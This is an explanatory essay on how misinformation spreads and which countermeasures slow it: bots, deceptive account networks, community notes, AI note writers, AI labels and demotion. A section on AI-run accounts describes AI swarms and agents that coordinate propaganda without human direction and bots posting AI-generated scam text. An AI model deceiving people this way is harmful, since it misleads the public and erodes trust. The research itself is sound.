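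Nobody has shown how many of these posts added to the misinformation people see rather than replacing other misinformation. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misinformation got about 12 percent more impressions than comparable misinformation of other kinds. It may have reached people whom older falsehoods had missed, or more engaging fakes may have drawn views from less engaging ones without changing the total. To tell which, researchers would need to know what share of all views goes to misinformation each year, and only the platforms have the data to calculate it.

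A different theory holds that falsehoods spread more easily when people are overloaded with posts. A group at Indiana University published a model in which heavy information load and limited attention explained why false stories spread as widely as true ones. The group later retracted the paper after finding an error in its analysis, as Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) report in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*. Their newer explanation gives fake accounts a larger role.

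### What bots contribute

For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues collected 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 low-credibility sites between May 2016 and March 2017. Botometer, a bot-detection tool, labeled 6 percent of a sample of the accounts as bots. Those accounts posted 31 percent of the tweets, about seven times as many per account as the rest. Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after a story appeared. People retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people, and when bots shared more, human sharing rose more than proportionally.

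These results fit the idea that bots start cascades which people then carry on, but they don't prove it. Shao and colleagues looked at the early phase of only the 1,000 most viral stories. Automated accounts react faster than people, so they may have shared stories that didn't spread widely just as early. Bots may also copy stories that are already popular, which would make human and bot sharing rise together even if the bots had no influence.

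The bot labels are uncertain too. If Botometer made mistakes as often in 2016 as it did with the supersharers of 2020, many of the accounts labeled as bots belonged to enthusiastic people. An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation*, a German collection of reactions to the study, said Twitter may later have limited the visibility of some bot-boosted tweets, which tweet counts wouldn't show.

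Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They traced about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked stories that roughly 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. When they removed the bots, using two detection methods, false stories still spread further and faster. Bots had sped up true and false stories about equally, so human choices explained the difference.

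The two studies answer different questions and can both be right. Suppose a false story gets 10 posts without bots and a true one gets 2, and bots double both. The false story still gets five times as many posts as the true one, as Vosoughi and colleagues would predict, but it now gets 20 posts instead of 10.

Shao and colleagues add that the other study overlooked bots that reshare links first posted by people. If a bot reshares a person's post and ten people then reshare it from the bot, deleting the bot from the data leaves those ten reshares, which then look like purely human spread. Advice could prevent those ten reshares because people made them.

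*Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* notes that some earlier studies found bots were clearly present but had little effect on the conversation.

Researchers can't ethically release thousands of fake accounts to measure their effects, so Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated them in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*. The researchers ran SimSoM, the simulator in which users reshare from short feeds, on a real network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts. They had the fake accounts post only messages of zero quality, and compared the average quality of posts in genuine users' feeds with and without the fake accounts.

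Average quality depended most on how many genuine users followed the fake accounts. When each user had a 10 percent chance of following each fake account, average quality fell to less than half. When the chance was 1 percent, giving the fake accounts' posts 64 times the exposure reduced quality to less than 70 percent, and giving them all the maximum appeal reduced it to about 70 percent. Combining all three tactics, with the 10 percent chance of following, reduced it to 30 percent.

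A 64-fold boost lowers average quality by roughly a third, so its effect is far from additive, which supports the point about finite attention. But the simulated feed lists each message only once, however many accounts share it, so repeating a message raises its rank without taking up more of the feed. A text generator could write 64 different versions, each with its own place in the feed, so the simulation may understate the effect of almost free AI content.

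The 10 percent chance is also high, since with 100 fake accounts the average user would follow ten of them. If the simulation is right about what matters, not following unfamiliar accounts may help more than not sharing their posts. Not following them would help less where feeds mostly recommend posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Truong and colleagues also compared how many accounts reshared a message with how many saw it. For messages from the fake accounts, views grew roughly as the number of reshares to the power 0.8, probably because audiences overlap. A message with 22 percent fewer reshares would therefore have about 18 percent fewer views. If real networks behave similarly, the table slightly overstates how much restraint reduces reach.

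### Networks of fake accounts

Better evidence on real operations comes from Meta's records. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 networks that Meta had removed for misleading people about who was behind them. Thirteen were influence operations in which fake accounts were central, and the other 36 were run for money and used politics as one of their subjects. Together they reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, or 15 percent of American adults active there.

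The largest influence network belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users, while reshares by accounts that Meta had not linked to the network reached 13 million. Some people saw both, so the total audience was 13.4 million. About nine in ten of them saw the network's posts only through those reshares.

This is the clearest evidence that restraint can matter against fake accounts. Across all the networks, only 5.67 percent of the people who saw the posts on Facebook, about 2.1 million, reshared any. If they had all held back, Rally Forge would have kept roughly a tenth of its audience. Recommended posts now make up more of the Facebook Feed than they did in 2020, so a similar network might depend less on resharing today.

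The records also support the argument that reaching people is the hard part. The 49 networks made 81,729 Facebook posts of their own, but three networks reached nearly 80 percent of all viewers, and eight reached fewer than 1,000 people each. Among study participants who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political content they saw on Facebook. But the data cover only networks that Meta caught, and a network that escaped detection may have reached more people.

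Appel and colleagues also looked for effects on people's knowledge and attitudes. People who had seen posts from two of the money-making networks were worse at telling true from false information, but the difference largely disappeared after adjusting for what those people were like beforehand. The researchers warn against concluding either that the posts had an effect or that they had none.

### Accounts run by AI

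All of these networks predate today's language models. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could remove the limits that staffing costs put on such operations. They describe swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, work toward a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. As an example of the old limits, they cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, where one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

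Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms as conditional on platforms rewarding coordinated messages from unclear sources, and they say that a move to smaller communities or verified outlets could reduce them. USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC study finds AI agents can autonomously coordinate propaganda campaigns* reports that AI agents can organize a campaign without human direction, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them this way at scale on a real platform.

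Researchers have so far documented more modest cases. In 2023, a team found more than a thousand bots posting AI-generated text to promote cryptocurrency scams. One of the researchers explains in Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) that they detected the network because its operators had carelessly posted messages in which ChatGPT declined a request. This method would miss more careful operators, so nobody knows what fraction of such bots the team found.

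*Generative propaganda* examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet as part of a Russian influence operation. The site copied most of its articles from other outlets or rewrote them with AI. It also helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including a widely shared claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The copied and rewritten articles made the site look like a working newspaper, but the invented stories were few and carefully made. The amount of AI text an operation produces may therefore be a poor guide to how far its falsehoods spread.

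In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looked for AI-driven campaigns in posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Detectors that judge one message at a time make too many mistakes to determine whether a campaign exists. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated, and a detector catches 18 of them but also flags 5 percent of the human posts. People wrote 49 of the 67 posts it flags.

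Grimme's method therefore combines the detector's results by time, user and topic. If 20 people post about the same topic within an hour, a detector with a 5 percent error rate will wrongly flag about one of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags eight or more is about three in a million, so a cluster of that size is strong evidence that the flags are not all mistakes. But the errors may not be independent, since volunteers who paste the same campaign slogan could all trigger the same mistake.

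The method detected artificial campaigns planted in real data, then found coordinated activity and increasing amounts of AI-generated content in the election posts. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) describes coordinated activity across several platforms before the same election. Whether restraint could have limited the posts depends on how many people saw them or passed them on, which neither result shows.

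### How false popularity misleads careful people

Fake accounts can mislead people who reason well. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the tap water is unsafe. She then sees five accounts say that it is, and believes each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true. If the five reached their views independently, the odds double five times, from 4 to 1 against to 8 to 1 in favor, and she should raise her estimate to 89 percent. If one operator runs all five accounts and would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the posts are no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 20 percent.

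Her arithmetic is sound in both cases, but she wrongly assumes that the five accounts are independent, and she has little chance of checking. Operators of older bot networks often posted the same words from many accounts, which anyone could notice. With a language model, operators can phrase each post differently and give each account its own history.

Ana could protect herself by ignoring how many people agree, but she would lose good evidence if the five were neighbors who had each noticed a strange smell from the tap. It is better to ask where each of them got the information, because five accounts that all rely on the same clip provide no more evidence than the clip itself.

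Real people can copy one another too. Lou and colleagues note that people who see one another's beliefs become more alike in their judgments and more confident, but less accurate. Schroeder and colleagues worry that fake accounts will deliberately set off the same process by making a view look popular in several communities at once. People who mistake this for a real consensus may then share the view themselves.

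False popularity can also undo other people's restraint. A man might share the water clip only after two accounts have shown it to him. If two fake accounts in his feed have already done so, his friends' restraint makes no difference to him. This could happen only if he followed the fake accounts or a ranking system showed him their posts.

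## Which platform measures slow spread more than advice to individuals?

Advice changes one person's behavior at a time. A platform can attach a correction or label that everyone who sees a post will see, or adjust its ranking system so that fewer people see the post. These measures also affect people who never heard the advice or would have ignored it. How much they slow false posts depends mainly on how early they start and how many posts they cover.

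### Community notes on the posts that get one

Volunteers write and rate community notes on X. The platform's software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and publishes a note only if raters with different viewpoints support it, so even a large partisan group can't easily publish its own notes.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts that had proposed notes from March to June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a "synthetic control," a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, chosen to match the post's views, likes, replies and reposts before its note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts than their controls, 44.1 percent fewer likes, 21.9 percent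 fewer replies and 13.5 percent fewer views.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a different method on a larger sample. They compared the change in reposts after a post received a note with the change over the same hours for similar posts without one. Reposts fell by 62.0 percent on average, and the effect grew from 38.6 percent in the first hour to 68.2 percent in the twelfth. Users deleted 17.3 percent of posts with notes and 9.8 percent of the others.

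Neither team could randomly choose which posts got notes. But X ran its own randomized test, and Slaughter and colleagues report that people in the test who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost misleading posts. So the evidence that notes discourage sharing is strong.

These results also bear on restraint, because a note works largely by making people unwilling to repost. Reposts nearly halved, but views fell by only about a seventh, presumably because the author's followers and people who were recommended the post kept seeing it. The note may also have drawn some people to the post. On posts noted after more than 47 hours, new views were 13.6 percent higher than for the controls.

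### Late notes, and posts without one

Over a post's lifetime, notes cut reposts by only 11.6 percent and views by 5.5 percent. By the time the average note appeared, about three quarters of the reposts had already happened. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of posting cut total reposts by 24.9 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for notes that took 12 to 23 hours and 0.1 percent for notes that took longer than 47 hours.

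The delay explains most of the gap between the two sets of figures. In the larger sample, posts with notes collected half of their reposts within 6.25 hours, while the median note appeared after 18.1 hours. If the number of reposts still to come halves every 6.25 hours, 13 percent remain after 18.1 hours. Removing 62 percent of the remaining reposts reduces the total by 8 percent.

In an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect on engagement overall. They compared posts from before and after X made notes visible to all US users in October 2022. Retweets of posts with displayed notes fell by 35.5 percent relative to misleading posts without them. But retweets of posts that volunteers had marked as accurate fell by 39.5 percent on the same comparison. Those posts couldn't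 carry a displayed note, so something other than the notes probably caused the drop.

This result doesn't contradict the later ones. When the researchers compared posts with notes directly to the accurate posts, they estimated a 17 percent fall in retweets for the US launch, with a 95 percent interval from a 41 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. The 11.6 percent reduction that Slaughter and colleagues found is well within that range. The study shows that notes did not drastically change engagement with misleading posts, but it couldn't have detected an effect of 11.6 percent.

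Most proposed Community Notes never appear. Of 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, X displayed 10.0 percent, and 30.2 percent of those later disappeared when their status changed, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024. Notes usually fail to appear because they get too few ratings. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 percent of about 30,000 notes on health posts received too few votes for a verdict.

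Small communities do worst. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that raters had found no note helpful in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each. The water clip would face a similar problem even in English. Few raters outside the town would care about it, and raters in the town might not disagree with one another often enough for the software to recognize a broad consensus.

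### What AI note writers have changed

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed per day by 86.0 percent. X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52 percent of the notes displayed in June 2026 but used only 22 percent of the ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that start badly. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had no human proposal, so many of them would probably have had no note without the AI writers.

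Outside studies disagree about how AI notes compare with human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that 18.0 percent of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a field test by Li and Bakker (2026), found the opposite, with 13.07 percent of AI notes and 18.02 percent of human notes appearing. The AI in that test submitted its notes late and so collected fewer ratings. R Street's figure overstates how well AI writers do. X limits how many notes they may submit if too many fail, so they choose their posts carefully.

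AI can write a note in minutes, but people still have to rate it. Posts in the broadest list that X supplies to AI writers have a median age of 185 minutes, according to Miller and colleagues. In R Street's data, AI notes that got a verdict did so after a median of 6.0 hours, about as long as human notes took. A typical AI note would therefore appear roughly nine hours after the post. Under the halving rule above, 36 percent of reposts would still remain at that point, and the note would cut the total by about 23 percent. That is nearly three times the effect of a note at 18 hours, and close to what Slaughter and colleagues measured for notes that appeared within 12 hours.

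X is also experimenting with notes that humans and AI write together. An experienced contributor flags a post, an AI drafts the note, and raters suggest changes that the AI can adopt, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

Reusing notes is a more promising way to save ratings. X already shows a note about a picture or video on other posts with the same media. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tried this with written claims, matching notes from X to posts on Bluesky, a smaller rival. Of 340 claims, 140 had appeared on Bluesky, and 47.8 percent of the matching posts went up when a helpful note already existed. Reuse would help against synthetic content that is easy to produce, because volunteers can't rate a new note each time a program rewords a claim. However, when the team's software picked posts from the live stream,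 27 percent of its matches were wrong.

AI writers also depend on professional fact-checkers. R Street found that they often cite Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking program in the United States with community notes. If the change leaves American fact-checkers with less money, AI writers on every platform will have fewer sources.

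### Labels on AI-generated content

An AI label identifies an image as AI-generated but leaves viewers to judge whether what it shows is true. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested such labels on 1,018 Dutch adults. Each participant saw one AI-generated image with a false claim about climate change or immigration. One group saw a "Made with AI" label, another a fact-checkers' label, a third a community note, and the fourth saw the image with no message. All three messages also said that the claim was misleading, so the AI label was stronger than those on real platforms.

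On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the image's credibility at 3.72 without a message, 3.50 with the AI label, 3.46 with the fact-check and 3.33 with the note. The differences were not significant, though the ratings with a message were all lower, as expected. On immigration, the note did lower agreement with the false claim, from 3.31 to 2.56. It reduced the image's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who are the hardest to persuade in other ways. The study did not measure sharing.

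Other survey experiments suggest that labels have limited effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), AI-written messages about public policy shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labeling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made people in Britain see a text as less accurate but did not significantly change their support for the policy it described.

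Labels may affect engagement more than belief. *AI labels reduce social media engagement* (Sørensen) describes two online experiments at Copenhagen Business School with almost 700 participants. When posts were labeled as AI-generated, emotional engagement fell by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts and 27 for informative ones. A drop like that could lower a clip's ranking. But the experiments used ordinary posts, so labels would limit the spread of a harmless AI-generated sunset as well as a fake confession. People also have to notice the label, and one of the researchers says Meta's own figures show that only 0.006 percent of users engage with one.

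No field experiment seems to have measured whether AI labels slow misinformation. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* registers a randomized trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, but no results appear to be public.

Platforms also fail to label many fakes. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. The platforms had labeled only 33 percent of the deepfakes they found on sensitive subjects, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. They also uploaded files from ten AI tools, and most of the files contained machine-readable marks. The platforms labeled 61 percent of the uploads, ranging from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X.

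If a label cut a deepfake's spread by 30 percent, which would be a large effect, labeling one deepfake in three would cut total spread by 10 percent. The real benefit could be smaller, because people may assume that unlabeled deepfakes are genuine. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels increased belief in unlabeled, misleading AI content.

### When everybody trusts the same signal

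A platform can also show an AI system's verdict on whether a story is true. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, worked out how such a verdict affects a series of users. In their model, each user combines a private impression, the AI's verdict and the judgments that earlier users left in public. A signal that is right with probability ρ has the weight

L = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

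If people are right 60 percent of the time, a private impression has a weight of 0.41. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time has a weight of 1.39, or about 3.4 impressions. The first user should therefore follow the AI, whatever she thinks. The next user learns nothing new from her choice, so he follows the AI too, and so does everyone after him. A thousand users who agree provide no more evidence than the AI alone. The AI gets one story in five wrong, and on those stories all thousand users are wrong. If 101 people had judged the story separately, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

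A slightly better AI can even leave the crowd worse off. Suppose the AI is right 59 percent of the time, slightly less often than the users. Users' private impressions then still affect the crowd's verdicts. In the model, the crowd eventually corrects 47 percent of the AI's mistakes and overturns 21 percent of its correct verdicts, so it ends up right on about 66 percent of stories. If the AI improves to 60 percent, everybody follows it and the crowd is right only 60 percent of the time. The crowd doesn't regain its earlier accuracy until the AI reaches 66 percent.

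Real users follow the AI less readily than the model's users do. Lu and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment and found that the average person gave the AI's verdict less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people. A minority followed the AI immediately. In simulations, showing different users verdicts from different AI systems made the crowd more reliable.

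Community notes could develop the same weakness because one program now writes more than half of the notes displayed. If it misinterprets a type of story, it will do so on many posts at once. Human raters are a check on this, but they judge text the program wrote and sources it chose.

### Demotion and the law

Demotion means a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. It could have a large effect because it doesn't depend on persuading anyone. The average AI-generated misleading post in Drolsbach and colleagues' data had 2.8 million impressions, about 2.2 million more than if each follower had seen it once. If all of those extra impressions came from recommendations and X halved them, the post would lose 39 percent of its impressions.

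Nobody outside the platform companies seems to have published a causal estimate of how demotion affects the spread of a false post. The closest experiment removed all reshares, true and false, from Facebook feeds.

Platforms' disclosures show that they use demotion, but not how well it works. EU law requires platforms to file a reason for each moderation decision in a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 9.31 percent of Instagram's entries between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that Instagram had removed or demoted the content in 99.97 percent of these cases. The entries don't show how many views the demoted posts lost. Yicai Global's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* reports that the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu restricts the distribution of AI-generated posts without a clear label.

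Speed matters for these measures, as it does for notes. *Modelling and Evaluating Early-Stage Interventions for Mitigating Misinformation Spread* (2026) assumes that about half of all impressions occur in the first 80 minutes. In its simulations, a combination of advance warnings, automatic labels and fast fact-checks left roughly half as many active spreaders when it started within one hour as when it started after six hours. A platform that waits for a community note before demoting a post would miss that window. If it relies on software to flag posts instead, it will demote some true ones.

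Current law mostly requires labels, but the evidence that they slow spread is weak. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, probably including many who would post something like the water clip. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to elections, public health and civic debate. It lists marking deepfakes as one option but doesn't require any particular measure. China has required platforms to display AI labels since September 2025, according to Xiong's *The Label Mandate*.

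### The measures side by side

Most of the entries on bots in this table are inferences from how each measure works, since hardly any of these studies tested a measure against bots.

| Measure | Who must act | What researchers measured | Size of effect | Evidence | Against bots | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts as ads | Advertiser, then each user | Low-quality retweets and protest hashtags from recent sharers | −3.7% | Field experiment, Lin and colleagues | Bots ignore them | Needs constant repetition |
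| Videos about manipulation | Advertiser, then each user | Angry or fearful posts and links to unreliable sites | No meaningful difference | Field experiment with few viewers, Roozenbeek and colleagues | Bots ignore them | Few targeted users see them |
| Pop-up before sharing | Platform | Users' own views of confirmed misinformation | −5.25% | Field experiment, Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues | Stops only simple bots | Interrupts harmless sharing, and wears off |
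| Prompt to add a comment | Platform | All retweets and quote tweets | −20% | Twitter's before-and-after figures | Stops only simple bots | Holds back mostly harmless posts |
| Vouching for a post | Platform and user | Gap between share rates for true and false posts | +17 points | Simulated platform, Howe and colleagues | Bots can lie | Blocks some true posts |
| Forwarding limits | Messaging app | Speed and reach of messages | Slower; smaller reach only if strict | Model, Melo and colleagues | Operators can add accounts | Holds back true messages too |
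| Notice that others flagged a post | Platform and users | Share of false posts that users liked | From 10% to 3% or less | Simulated network, Lazard and colleagues | Bots can flag true posts | Unpopular true posts may disappear |
| Community notes | Volunteers and platform | Reposts of posts with notes | −46.1% after the note, −11.6% in total | Matched comparison, Slaughter and colleagues | Cover bots' posts, but new versions may need new notes | Volunteers' time, and delay |
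| AI labels | AI companies, platforms and posters | Credibility of false AI images | No significant difference | Survey experiment, Weikmann and colleagues | Cover bots' posts if the platform detects AI | Penalize harmless AI content |
| AI credibility verdicts | Platform | Weight that users give the verdict | Three to six other people's judgments | Model fitted to an experiment, Lu and colleagues | Cover bots' posts | One error misleads many people |
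| Feed without reshares | Platform | Content from untrustworthy sources | −30.6% | Field experiment, Guess and colleagues | Removes bots' reshares too | Users learn less news |
| Demoting single posts | Platform | Number of Instagram's decisions | Effect on reach unknown | Disclosures, Rijsbosch and colleagues | Covers bots' posts | Hidden mistakes |
| Circuit breaker after four hours | Platform | All posts about a story | −45.3% | Model, Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Slows bots and people alike | Slows true breaking news |
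| Deletion after 30 minutes | Platform | All posts about a story | −93.8% | Model, Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Removes bots' posts too | Assumes the platform finds every post |
| Suspending supersharers | Platform | Links to fake news sites | −66.8% | Calculation from past tweets, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues | Operators can open new accounts | Silences real voters |

The percentages in this table can't be ranked against each other, because each is a share of something different. The 46.1 percent for community notes covers only what happened to posts after they got a note. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, 16.9 percent of posts got a note, and notes cut those posts' total reposts by 11.6 percent. If all posts in the sample had been equally popular, notes would have cut the sample's reposts by about 2 percent. Posts with notes tend to be more popular, so 3 percent may be closer.

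The 3.7 percent for accuracy prompts is also an average that includes many people who never saw a prompt, but it covers two or three weeks of activity by selected users. To find out whether notes or prompts prevent more sharing, a platform would have to test both on the same posts and count the same outcome. Still, when a post gets a note within a few hours, the note clearly prevents far more sharing than a prompt would have.

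### Does advice distract from changing the system?

The psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein think their fellow behavioral scientists have put too much effort into changing individuals. Their paper *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) distinguishes measures that help individuals behave better within a system from measures that change the system, such as taxes and regulation. They argue that individual measures usually achieve little and draw attention and support away from systemic ones. Companies that would lose from regulation have an interest in this shift of attention. The oil company BP, for example, popularized the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

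Much of the evidence on misinformation suggests that accuracy prompts have small effects, while platforms decide what to recommend to billions of people.

It is harder to establish whether accuracy prompts reduce support for platform regulation. The best evidence comes from climate policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), found that people became less supportive of a carbon tax when they heard about a nudge that would enroll households in green energy by default. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with accuracy prompts and platform regulation. Meta tested prompts in 2023 and ended its US fact-checking program two years later, but that doesn't show that the prompts led to the decision.

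Defenders of individual measures could reply that a platform can prompt users and also add notes or demote posts. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulations, a combined package did more than a nudge alone. The climate experiments offer some evidence for this reply, because the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when people learned how little the nudge would achieve and the tax seemed less costly. This suggests that campaigns are most likely to weaken support for regulation when they exaggerate what restraint can do.

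Individual and systemic measures are also harder to separate on social media than in climate policy, because community notes are a systemic measure run by individuals. Users help choose which posts AI writers see by requesting notes, and volunteers decide which notes appear by rating them. R Street counted 304 ratings for every AI note displayed and 908 for every human one. In 2023, the average displayed note prevented 259 reposts over the following two days. If notes still work as well, each rating of an AI note prevents nearly one repost on average, and each rating of a human note prevents more than a quarter of one.

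By the earlier estimate from WeChat data, a typical user who only stops sharing false posts prevents one post for every 23 to 113 false posts they see. The comparison overstates the benefit of rating, because the posts in the 2023 sample were unusually popular and one more rating often changes nothing. But it suggests that people who want to do more than scroll past false posts could usefully spend a few minutes rating notes.
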